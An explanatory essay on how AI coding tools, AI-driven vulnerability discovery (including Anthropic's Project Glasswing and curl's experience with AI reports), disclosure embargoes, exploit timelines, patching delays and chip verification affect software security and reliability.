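Google's DORA programme, which surveys software professionals about how quickly and reliably they deliver changes, put adoption of AI tools at 90% in its 2025 report. Respondents can say whether their software has become less stable, but they can't report faults that nobody has noticed. *Agentic Much?* (2026) gives a lower figure, based on code instead of survey answers. It searched 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for traces of coding agents, which are AI tools that can carry out a whole programming task, and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted them by February 2026.

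*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The technology chief measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The researchers used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for the general trend using colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

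The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, and by the end about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat, as did the fixes they made after merging. The developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues are cautious about how much of the increase AI caused.

A flat rate is reassuring about the average change, especially since the added pull requests were larger than before. But if each engineer makes twice as many changes and the same share goes wrong, a company with the same number of engineers has twice as many bad changes. In the earlier example, raising the supply of new faults from 10 to 20 a week would eventually double the number of latent faults from 500 to 1,000, unless discovery also improved.

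The flat rate of reversals per change also depends on people noticing mistakes, and they had less time to look. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and approved more of them without comment. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. This may do no harm if the automated reviewers are good at finding faults, but the flat rate can't show that they are.

Human review seems to be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were in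 use. The figure for other changes was 46%, so the decline isn't limited to AI-assisted changes. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers, most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without explicit review.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports somewhat different results. Project maintainers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but wrote more comments on those from four of the five agents. They may have merged agents' pull requests faster because the agents had narrower, better-defined tasks. Longer pull requests can also receive more comments each but fewer per line.

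### Larger releases and missing measurements

Developers who adopt AI tools increase their code output far more than their software releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used the tools. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more code changes but only 30% more releases. The researchers attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people, such as review.

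They also wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Dividing the averages gives roughly 13 times as many lines per release, although much of that code may never have reached users. Firefox's faster schedule appealed because it put less into each release, but AI seems to be putting more into each one. When one of these larger releases fails, programmers have more code to search, and they wrote less of it themselves.

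These studies are observational, and neither matching nor comparing each developer with his own past fully replaces random assignment. The randomised trials that He and colleagues review mainly measured speed. In several, developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, while in another, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. A controlled experiment on quality found that code written with AI was no harder for later developers to maintain. This is encouraging, but easily maintained code can still contain a vulnerability.

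To measure security directly, researchers would have to count the vulnerabilities found in AI-written code and in comparable human code over several years. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The measures that He and colleagues used can register a vulnerability only after someone has found it and changed the code. At their company, the share of AI-authored changes rose most steeply after November 2025, and much of the AI-authored code was therefore less than six months old when the data ended. Because the company labels these changes, researchers could in a few years trace each newly discovered vulnerability to the pull request that introduced it.

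## Finding vulnerabilities in existing software

Most vulnerabilities that people find are in old code, as they were in both editions of Firefox. Finding and fixing them should make software safer if the supply of vulnerabilities is limited and if searchers find the ones that attackers would otherwise have used.

### Rescorla's doubt

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned both assumptions. Suppose a researcher discovers a vulnerability that nobody else knows about. If he reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines that don't have the patch yet. Call the cost of these attacks $C_{pub}$. If he stays silent, there may be no attacks at all. But with probability $p$ an attacker finds the same flaw and exploits it in secret, at a cost of $C_{priv}$, until someone notices and the public attacks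 follow anyway. Reporting the flaw lowers the expected damage only if

$$p\,(C_{priv}+C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, $p$ has to be above 80%.

Rescorla estimated $p$ from the rate at which people found vulnerabilities. A falling rate would suggest a limited pool, in which someone else might well find any given flaw, while a constant rate would suggest a pool so large that two people would rarely find the same one. He found no convincing decline for the operating systems Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 and FreeBSD 4.0, and his data could not rule out a constant rate.

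The formula leaves out theft, which is how the NSA's exploit reached the criminals behind WannaCry. The result also depends on how quickly users install patches, since prompt installation would shrink $C_{pub}$.

### Does the pool shrink?

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter looked for a decline in vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They reasoned that if OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They identified the version that introduced each of 140 vulnerabilities that came to light between May 1998 and November 2005.

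Of these vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. People found 51 of the 87 in the first three years and 21 in the last three. This decline was statistically significant but slow, and the median lifetime of these old vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years. Ozment had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set (Ozment 2005), but later told readers to use the slower figures.

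The study couldn't measure search effort because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched or for how long. Part of the decline could therefore be due to fewer people looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of fixes may therefore partly reflect how many people were working on security.

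In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, up to 2020. Both became less vulnerable with age, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

Then in April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, a figure cited in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). The previous year's record, apparently also for a single month, was 31, according to *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl* in the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se. Much of the increase came from searching with a new AI model. Some of the bugs may have been in recent code, but a jump this large suggests that the earlier decline reflected how many faults people could still find with existing tools. Faults those tools missed could have stayed in the browser for years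 without affecting the trend.

### One attacker against a rich defender

Whether the defender's search helps also depends on whether it finds the same bugs as the attacker's. Anderson gave an example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). A large program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, has dozens of experts, the source code and 10 million hours of testing a year.

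If Brian tests for $h$ hours, the chance that he finds any particular bug is

$$1-e^{-h/1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

In 10 million hours, Brian has a 1% chance of finding any particular bug, and he finds about 10,000 bugs in total. Anderson's paper gives 10% and 100,000 bugs, which would fit 100 million hours, so Anderson may have left out a zero. The mistake makes his point look weaker than it is, because Brian actually has a 99% chance of missing Paddy's bug despite doing 10,000 times as much work.

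| Brian's testing per year | Bugs he finds in the first year | Chance that he has found Paddy's bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours (Anderson's figure) | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 million hours (fits Anderson's results) | about 95,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion hours (100 times Anderson's figure) | about 632,000 | 63% |

A hundredfold increase in effort raises Brian's chance to 63% after one year and 86% after two. If programmers fixed every bug as soon as Brian found it and never added another, Paddy would find about 100 bugs before Brian over the life of the program at Brian's original level of effort, and about one at the higher level. One bug may be enough for Paddy, but Anderson adds that perhaps only 1% of bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs about 100 helpers to find a useful one each year.

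The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. Suppose the program also has 1,000 easier bugs that each take a million hours to find. Paddy now finds about two bugs a year, one easy and one hard. Brian finds almost all the easy ones in his original 10 million hours, so the chance that he has found a given bug of Paddy's rises from 1% to about 50%. A small number of easy bugs makes a large difference because both sides find them first.

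### How often do two people find the same flaw?

When Rescorla's paper came out, a critic on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, others were very likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that researchers had not studied enough. Herr, Schneier and Morris point out that a government's decision to disclose a flaw depends partly on how likely someone else is to discover and misuse it, in a paper whose abstract Schneier (2017) posted in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*.

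The research organisation RAND published a lower estimate of the rediscovery rate, also in 2017. RAND studied flaws from a private collection of zero-day exploits, while Herr and his co-authors looked for duplicates in records of bugs reported in browsers and other popular software. Specialists who build secret exploits have good reason to look for flaws that others will miss. People who report bugs often run similar tools on the same popular programs, so they find the same flaws more often. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would have missed anyone else using the same flaw in secret.

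Neither estimate applies to all vulnerabilities. In the example with easy and hard bugs, the measured rediscovery rate would be nearly 100% among the easy ones and 1% among the hard ones.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers start from a valid input, change it at random, and keep the changed versions that make the program run code it had not reached before. Additional checks catch memory errors that would not crash the program by themselves. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed important open-source projects continuously since 2016.

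The returns from more testing fall quickly. In the earlier example with 50 faults of widely varying visibility, each tenfold increase in testing uncovered about ten more. If a fuzzer faces a similar mix, someone who has found ten bugs with one machine needs ten machines to find 20 in the same time, and 100 to find 30. Böhme and Falk found this pattern in fuzzing experiments published in 2020. Twice as many machines find the same bugs about twice as fast, but finding steadily more new bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

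This is bad news for a defender who wants to find every bug, but better news for one who only wants to stay ahead of a poorer attacker using the same fuzzer. That attacker will mostly find bugs the defender has already found. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker uses a different search method.

Pesoli and colleagues describe how AI models can read unfamiliar code, suggest where it might be wrong, write a test for the suspected fault and draft a report. The models still benefit from fuzzing tools, and Mozilla built its AI search for vulnerabilities on its existing fuzzing system.

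### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because of its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The company had already used an older model to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of them decades old. It then used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, these scans had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical severity.

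A candidate is only a suspected flaw or a crash. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and check whether a fix already exists. If the finding passes these checks, they write a report for the project's maintainers, the programmers who look after its code. The maintainers then have to assess the report, write a fix and release it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with the number of findings at each stage.

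| Stage | Findings on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Reported in total | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates, and roughly three-quarters had been neither reviewed nor sent to anyone. Even confirmed findings often wait to be reported, because writing the reports also takes people's time.

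Because reviewers are in short supply, Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers, in many cases at their request. In March, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) said that a human researcher would generally confirm each finding first, and that the company would try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. By November, 63% of the reports had gone out without outside review.

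In October Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a service that scans projects at their maintainers' request and emails them the results unchecked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which professional testers assessed 97 of the most serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to disclose, found 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and rejected one. Maintainers must check the service's results themselves, though, and by May several had told Anthropic that they were short of time and some had asked it to slow down.

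Maintainers have been fixing more, but their backlog has also grown. In June, Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) gave the dashboard's totals as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. By November, reports had roughly tripled and patches had risen more than sixfold, but the number of reports without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

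In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks. That average presumably covers only bugs that maintainers had patched, and including unpatched ones would raise it.

### Two counts of the fixes

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard.

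The dashboard includes every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report or published a notice about it. The ledger lists individual findings, and most entries show little detail until the flaw's secrecy period ends. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Many of the other 412 fixes are therefore probably in the ledger without a public "fixed" mark. VulnCheck's own records support this explanation, since they include 442 officially numbered vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, although a flaw can have a number without being fixed.

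By either count, maintainers had fixed only a small share of what Anthropic reported. VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings makes that share look smaller than it is, because maintainers have never seen most of those findings.

VulnCheck also noticed that entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), duplicates are findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The increase is therefore little evidence of rediscovery by outsiders, though it suggests that maintainers had more reports to read than the totals show. In October Anthropic said it had sent out nearly 5,000 unverified reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few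 Fixes*). The November dashboard shows only 3,225, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

Only two of the 442 vulnerabilities are known to have been exploited, which VulnCheck cites as evidence that the findings are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. That may be right, but a successful programme would also produce a low number, since its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers use them.

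### What counts as a vulnerability: curl

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, while the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed 11% of those they reviewed.

The curl team asked OSS Scanner to examine its code, and on 5 November it received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by project leader Stenberg (2026), reports that the team initially accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of the lowest severity. It classed another 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

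The two percentages conflict less than they seem to. If ordinary bugs are counted, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a real problem. The firms' figure also includes real bugs that a maintainer may decide not to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code. The firms also prioritized the findings that looked most serious, whereas the scanner rated all but one of the curl findings low in severity. The curl project had also recently made its criteria for calling something a vulnerability stricter.

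Maintainers have to spend time separating vulnerabilities from other bugs. If each report took an hour to assess, the team would have spent nine hours for every vulnerability it confirmed. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs were still pending. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they classified bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily. He said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

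Bad reports had been the bigger problem at the start of the year. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) reported that the curl project stopped paying rewards for bugs at the end of January because people were submitting reports of invented bugs, many of them written by AI. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically vanished since the spring. He said the project now had hundreds of mostly accurate reports to handle, and that AI had played some part in every report from the last few months. During one week that month, about ten reports arrived every day, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

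The team responded by making all but the most serious reports public, so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, conceded that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. He also wrote that whenever fixes are announced, researchers now feed them to their AI models to search for similar mistakes. A repair can therefore lead to more reports, at least until people have found the related bugs.

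It is hard to tell whether curl is running out of vulnerabilities. By May its developers had used AI tools to remove two or three hundred bugs, and when someone ran Mythos Preview on the code, the team accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities it reported. The etn.se article suggested that there might not be many left. Six months later, OSS Scanner found five more that the team accepted, and other people had reported others in between. New code may account for some of them. The five from OSS Scanner were of low severity, which is encouraging, but they came from a single scan.

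Stenberg thought that if the team had not requested the scan, someone else would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. If so, Rescorla's $p$ is much higher than he had reason to expect in 2004, because many people can now search the same code with similar models. Keeping quiet about a flaw would then prevent fewer attacks, which would strengthen the case for reporting it.

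### Successful clean-ups

Some software makers have quickly fixed large numbers of vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 using Mythos Preview, including 180 that it rated high-severity. An older Claude model had found 22 over two weeks. Mozilla's system removed duplicates, tracked each bug and tested the patches, so the engineers received findings they could act on.

Companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through Glasswing by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside. In March several AI and software companies, including Anthropic, gave $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers assess and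 fix reported vulnerabilities.

A well-made report also saves maintainers work. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that AI-generated reports had been appalling 18 months earlier. He found Anthropic's reports, including unedited model output, as good as those from people and sometimes better. The most useful ones included a working demonstration of the flaw, so an engineer could verify it right away.

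## Exploits against patches after disclosure

Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the fault was, since they can compare the patched program with the old one. If the new version rejects very long file names and the old version accepted them, an attacker knows to try long file names on machines that still run the old version.

### Keeping the fault secret until the patch

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a vulnerability privately to the vendor, and both keep it secret until a patch is ready, so that attackers do not learn of it first. Security researchers call this period an embargo. The finder usually limits it to 90 days, a figure that Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, helped make standard. After that, the finder publishes even if there is no patch, because a vendor with no deadline might leave the fault open for years while someone else finds it.

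Users may wait much longer than 90 days for protection. The security company Tuskira looked at what happened to Project Glasswing's findings and estimated that businesses install a fix three to five months after the private report, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. After the maintainers write the patch, vulnerability databases must list it, scanning tools must recognise it, and the business must test it.

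Embargoes are especially likely to leak in open-source software. Programmers usually work in public, so a fix can appear in the code before any release contains it. Other projects also build on that code. One flaw in ImageMagick, a program for processing images, can affect 18 or more packages that other people maintain, and each needs its own update.

Public clues to a software fault mattered less when an attacker had to notice them, understand them and write an exploit by hand. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn these clues into working exploits, so embargoes protect open-source users less and projects have to release patches faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his case.

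How much AI helps attackers exploit disclosed flaws depends on whether they previously lacked information or the ability to use it. Two vulnerabilities from 2023 suggest that ability was often the obstacle. Attackers quickly exploited a simple flaw in WooCommerce Payments, an add-on for online shops, once exploit code was public. A flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software also got immediate attention and public exploit code, but attackers took much longer to exploit it because they had to get past several memory protections. If AI can do that harder work, defenders will lose that extra time to patch.

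AI also makes it more likely that someone else will find the flaw during the embargo. If outsiders have a 0.5% chance of finding it each week, they have a 6% chance of finding it during a 90-day embargo, which is about 13 weeks. If better tools raise the weekly chance to 5%, the chance over the whole embargo rises to 49%. A shorter embargo reduces this risk but leaves the vendor less time to write and test the fix.

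There was little sign of this in the attacks of 2025. Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that most successful break-ins still came from basic human and systemic failures. He did not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have found the exploit in time to prevent that.

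### What a negative time to exploit means

Mandiant publishes the best-known figures for the mean time to exploit. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. The mean fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A mean of −7 days means that attackers exploited the vulnerabilities, on average, a week before the patch came out.

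The average covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports 138 of these for 2023, of which 97 were zero-days. Attackers first exploited the other 41 after the patch was released, most often within a month and nearly always within six months.

Each zero-day contributes a negative number, so the mean depends heavily on how many there are. If attackers exploit three of ten vulnerabilities 22 days before the patch and the other seven 28 days after it, the mean is 13 days. If seven are zero-days instead and the timings stay the same, the mean is −7 days. The mean can therefore drop by 20 days without any attacker getting faster at exploiting a published patch.

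A single flaw exploited long before its patch can also greatly change the average time from patch to first exploitation. The NSA used the flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before Microsoft fixed it. In a simple average of 138 vulnerabilities, a case like that would lower the mean by about 13 days, unless the analysts excluded it as an outlier. The most recent averages may also be too low, because they can't yet include vulnerabilities that attackers will first exploit later, such as two years after the patch.

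Attackers also seem to have become faster after disclosure. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) describe a shrinking gap between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its widespread use by several groups, and suspect that Chinese espionage groups have become better at sharing exploits. They also counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a steady rise in zero-days can't explain why the mean kept falling.

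A patch is still worth installing even if attacks began before its release. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software as a zero-day. Three more groups began exploiting it after Microsoft released patches in late July, and an organisation that installed the patches promptly could have kept those three out.

### How few vulnerabilities attackers use

Attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of those it knows attackers have used. It had more than 1,500 entries in February 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) puts the total in the public numbering system for vulnerabilities at more than 351,000 by May. The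 catalogue therefore covers about 0.4% of them.

The security company Rapid7 confirmed exploitation of 146 new vulnerabilities with a severity of at least 7 out of 10 in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 (*2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways*, 2026). The 2025 figure is still only 0.8% of the number disclosed. This share is somewhat too low, since some attacks go unnoticed and attackers will use some of the 2025 vulnerabilities later.

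Even public exploit code is a poor guide to which vulnerabilities attackers will use. When Mandiant's analysts checked the 2023 vulnerabilities with public exploit code, 72% had no known exploitation. The share exploited may be low partly because attacks take a lot of work. If so, AI could raise it. For now, a company that patches vulnerabilities in random order will spend nearly all its patching time on ones that nobody would have used against it.

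### How long installation takes

Organisations are slow to patch even the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue. They fully fixed only 26% of these vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, presumably counting only the vulnerabilities that were fully fixed, since most were not. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common starting point for breaches, accounting for 31% of them.

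Patching looks much better in another dataset, more than a billion records that the security company Qualys gave Verizon. Each vulnerability counts once for every machine that has it. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) puts the median time from detection to repair at nine days. Four weeks after CISA listed a vulnerability, 35% of these cases were still open, and about 9% stayed open with no prospect of a fix.

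Much of the difference probably comes from counting machines instead of organisations. A company that patches 990 laptops in nine days and the last ten in six weeks has a median of nine days per laptop, but takes six weeks to fix the vulnerability fully. If each machine had an independent 9% chance of staying unpatched, a company with 14 affected machines would have only a 27% chance of patching them all. Real machines aren't independent, but a small share of unpatched machines can still leave most organisations with at least one.

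The delays grew in 2025 mainly because there was more to patch. Abbasi counted 527 million cases, up from 296 million in 2024. His percentages imply that organisations closed about 343 million within four weeks, compared with 216 million a year earlier, but the backlog still grew because findings arrived faster than repairs. Some of the increase in cases may come from Qualys scanning more machines. The typical organisation in Verizon's larger sample had 16 catalogue vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11.

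Abbasi concludes that more staff or tools cannot close the gap under the present approach, and that companies need automated repair, which his employer sells. Verizon's researchers also suggested that there may be a limit to how quickly organisations can patch. Even the best fixed only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week after detection, according to a passage quoted by runZero, another security company. But this figure describes organisations in which people approve, test and schedule each patch.

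### Browsers, firewalls and factories

Browser makers avoid most of those steps. The browser downloads updates by itself and installs them when the user restarts it, so nobody has to read a security notice. Phones work similarly, although the maker of an Android phone often has to adapt Google's patch first and may stop doing so after a few years.

Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger browser protections are working, but they add that attackers have also become better at hiding. Automatic updates can't stop a zero-day, but they can make it less valuable by shortening the time it works after discovery.

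Edge devices are the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways that connect a company's network to the internet. Their share of the targets in breaches that exploited vulnerabilities rose from 3% to 22% in Verizon's 2025 report, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations fully patched about 54% of the edge-device vulnerabilities that Verizon examined and took a median of 32 days to do so, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That was better than the 38% fully patched across the whole catalogue that year.

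So poor patching can't be the only reason attackers favor edge devices. Anyone on the internet can reach them, and most can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025 and thought the true number was probably higher, because defenders struggle to detect attacks there.

Industrial equipment is harder still to update. A factory may have to stop production to patch a controller, and a regulator may have to approve the change. Tuskira found that businesses commonly spend two to six weeks testing patches for ordinary software packages, and longer on patches for software built into equipment. Industrial equipment also stays in use for a long time, sometimes for years after the manufacturer stops writing patches.

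### When the update does the damage

Businesses test patches because patches sometimes go wrong. A stricter input check can reject data that the software used to accept, and an update to one component may require new versions of several others. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) studied thousands of fixes in open-source projects and found that most were sound, but a small share left the vulnerability partly open and another small share broke something else.

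In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world within hours, including those of airlines and hospitals. The update was for Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates telling it what kinds of attack to look for. CrowdStrike had sent the faulty update to all its customers at once. The company soon withdrew it, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

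CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages. In a staged rollout, the vendor sends an update to a small group of machines, watches for problems, and sends it to more machines only if there are none. Suppose ten million machines need a patch that breaks one machine in a thousand. Sending the patch to all of them at once would break about 10,000 machines, while starting with 1% would break about 100 and let the vendor stop there.

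Staged rollout adds little delay if the stages are short. A vendor that updates 1% of machines today, another 9% tomorrow and the rest the day after delays the average machine by less than two days, which is small next to a median of 43 days. The delay matters more if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, and they can study the patch as soon as the first group has it. Small groups also miss rare problems. If the patch breaks one machine in a million, a first group of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure.

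### Choosing what to patch and isolating the rest

Where automatic updates aren't possible, a company has to choose what to patch first. Tuskira gives the example of a critical flaw in nginx, a widely used web server, at a company running 1,200 copies. The flaw may affect only copies with a particular feature switched on and configured in a certain way. Once the company also rules out the copies that outsiders can't reach and those behind a protective filter, three are left. It can patch those three immediately and test the update properly for the others.

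CISA's catalogue helps with this choice, but CISA adds a vulnerability only after attackers have exploited it. In 2025 organisations fixed 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the vulnerability, 30% more than in 2024. The total number of cases grew faster, so the share fixed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Against a zero-day, companies have to limit what an intruder can reach. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends isolating internet-facing web servers and keeping the systems that control everything else on a separate part of the network. This also helps in the 69% of breaches that begin in some other way, such as with a stolen password. But companies often rely on edge devices such as firewalls to keep outsiders away from the rest of the network, so a flaw in one of these devices can undo that isolation.

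Unlike a patch, isolation limits the damage from intruders who are already inside. Some espionage groups use a hidden program called BRICKSTORM to keep access to the devices they break into. It routinely survives restarts and standard repairs. In the cases Mandiant investigated, the intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

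## Checking chip designs before manufacture

Chip makers try to find faults while a design is still code, because a fault found in the first silicon may require them to manufacture the chip again. A software vendor can replace a faulty patch the next day.

### The cost of a second attempt

Manufacturing needs masks, which are patterned plates for printing each layer of a chip onto silicon. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), an industry forecast, put the cost of a set of masks and a device for testing the chips at about $1 million. For the advanced 3-nanometre process, the masks alone cost tens of millions, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Revising a chip after it has been made, known as a respin, means paying for new masks. A problem found only in finished silicon can also waste six to 12 months of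 work, according to Synopsys' *Software-Defined Hardware-Assisted Verification*. Both companies sell tools for checking designs, so they have a reason to stress the expense and delay.

Once a chip is on sale, its maker can change only parts of it. Intel's Pentium Pro of 1995 could load corrections to its internal instructions each time the computer started, but it had room for only 60 replacement instructions, as Shirriff (2024) notes in *Intel's $475 million error*. The original Pentium could not load corrections this way.

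### More cases than anyone can test

The obvious way to check a circuit is to try every input. Suppose it divides one 64-bit number by another. Each number has $2^{64}$ possible values, which makes $2^{128}$ pairs, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. A machine that tried a trillion pairs a second would need

$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{12}\times 3.15\times10^{7}}\approx 10^{19}\ \text{years}$$

where $3.15\times10^{7}$ is the number of seconds in a year. A million such machines would still need ten trillion years.

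Division is fairly easy to check because the answer depends only on the two numbers. Much of a chip has memory, so its response also depends on what it did before. A block with 300 bits of storage has $2^{300}$ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Four ways to check a design

Engineers check much of a design by simulation. They run a program that imitates the circuit and compare its output with that of a separate model. In constrained-random simulation, they write rules for legal inputs and let the computer choose at random within them, which produces combinations that nobody would have thought to test. For a memory controller, the rules might require valid addresses but direct many requests to the same address, where conflicts are likely.

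Simulation with random tests misses rare faults. If a fault affects one input in 9 billion, a billion random tests have only about a 10% chance of triggering it. Simulation also misses anything the rules exclude and any mistake that the model shares with the design.

Coverage measures which parts of the design the tests have exercised. Code coverage counts the lines that ran, while functional coverage counts how many of the situations engineers listed beforehand, such as a full queue or two requests arriving together, the tests have reached. Engineers can then adjust the rules to reach whatever the tests have missed. But they can only list situations they have thought of, and a test can reach a situation without triggering the fault in it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification Fails To Keep Up*, a discussion among industry experts, Andy Nightingale of the chip-technology company Arteris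 described customers whose blocks all passed their own tests with good coverage, but who found a problem when they connected them, perhaps because things happened in a different order.

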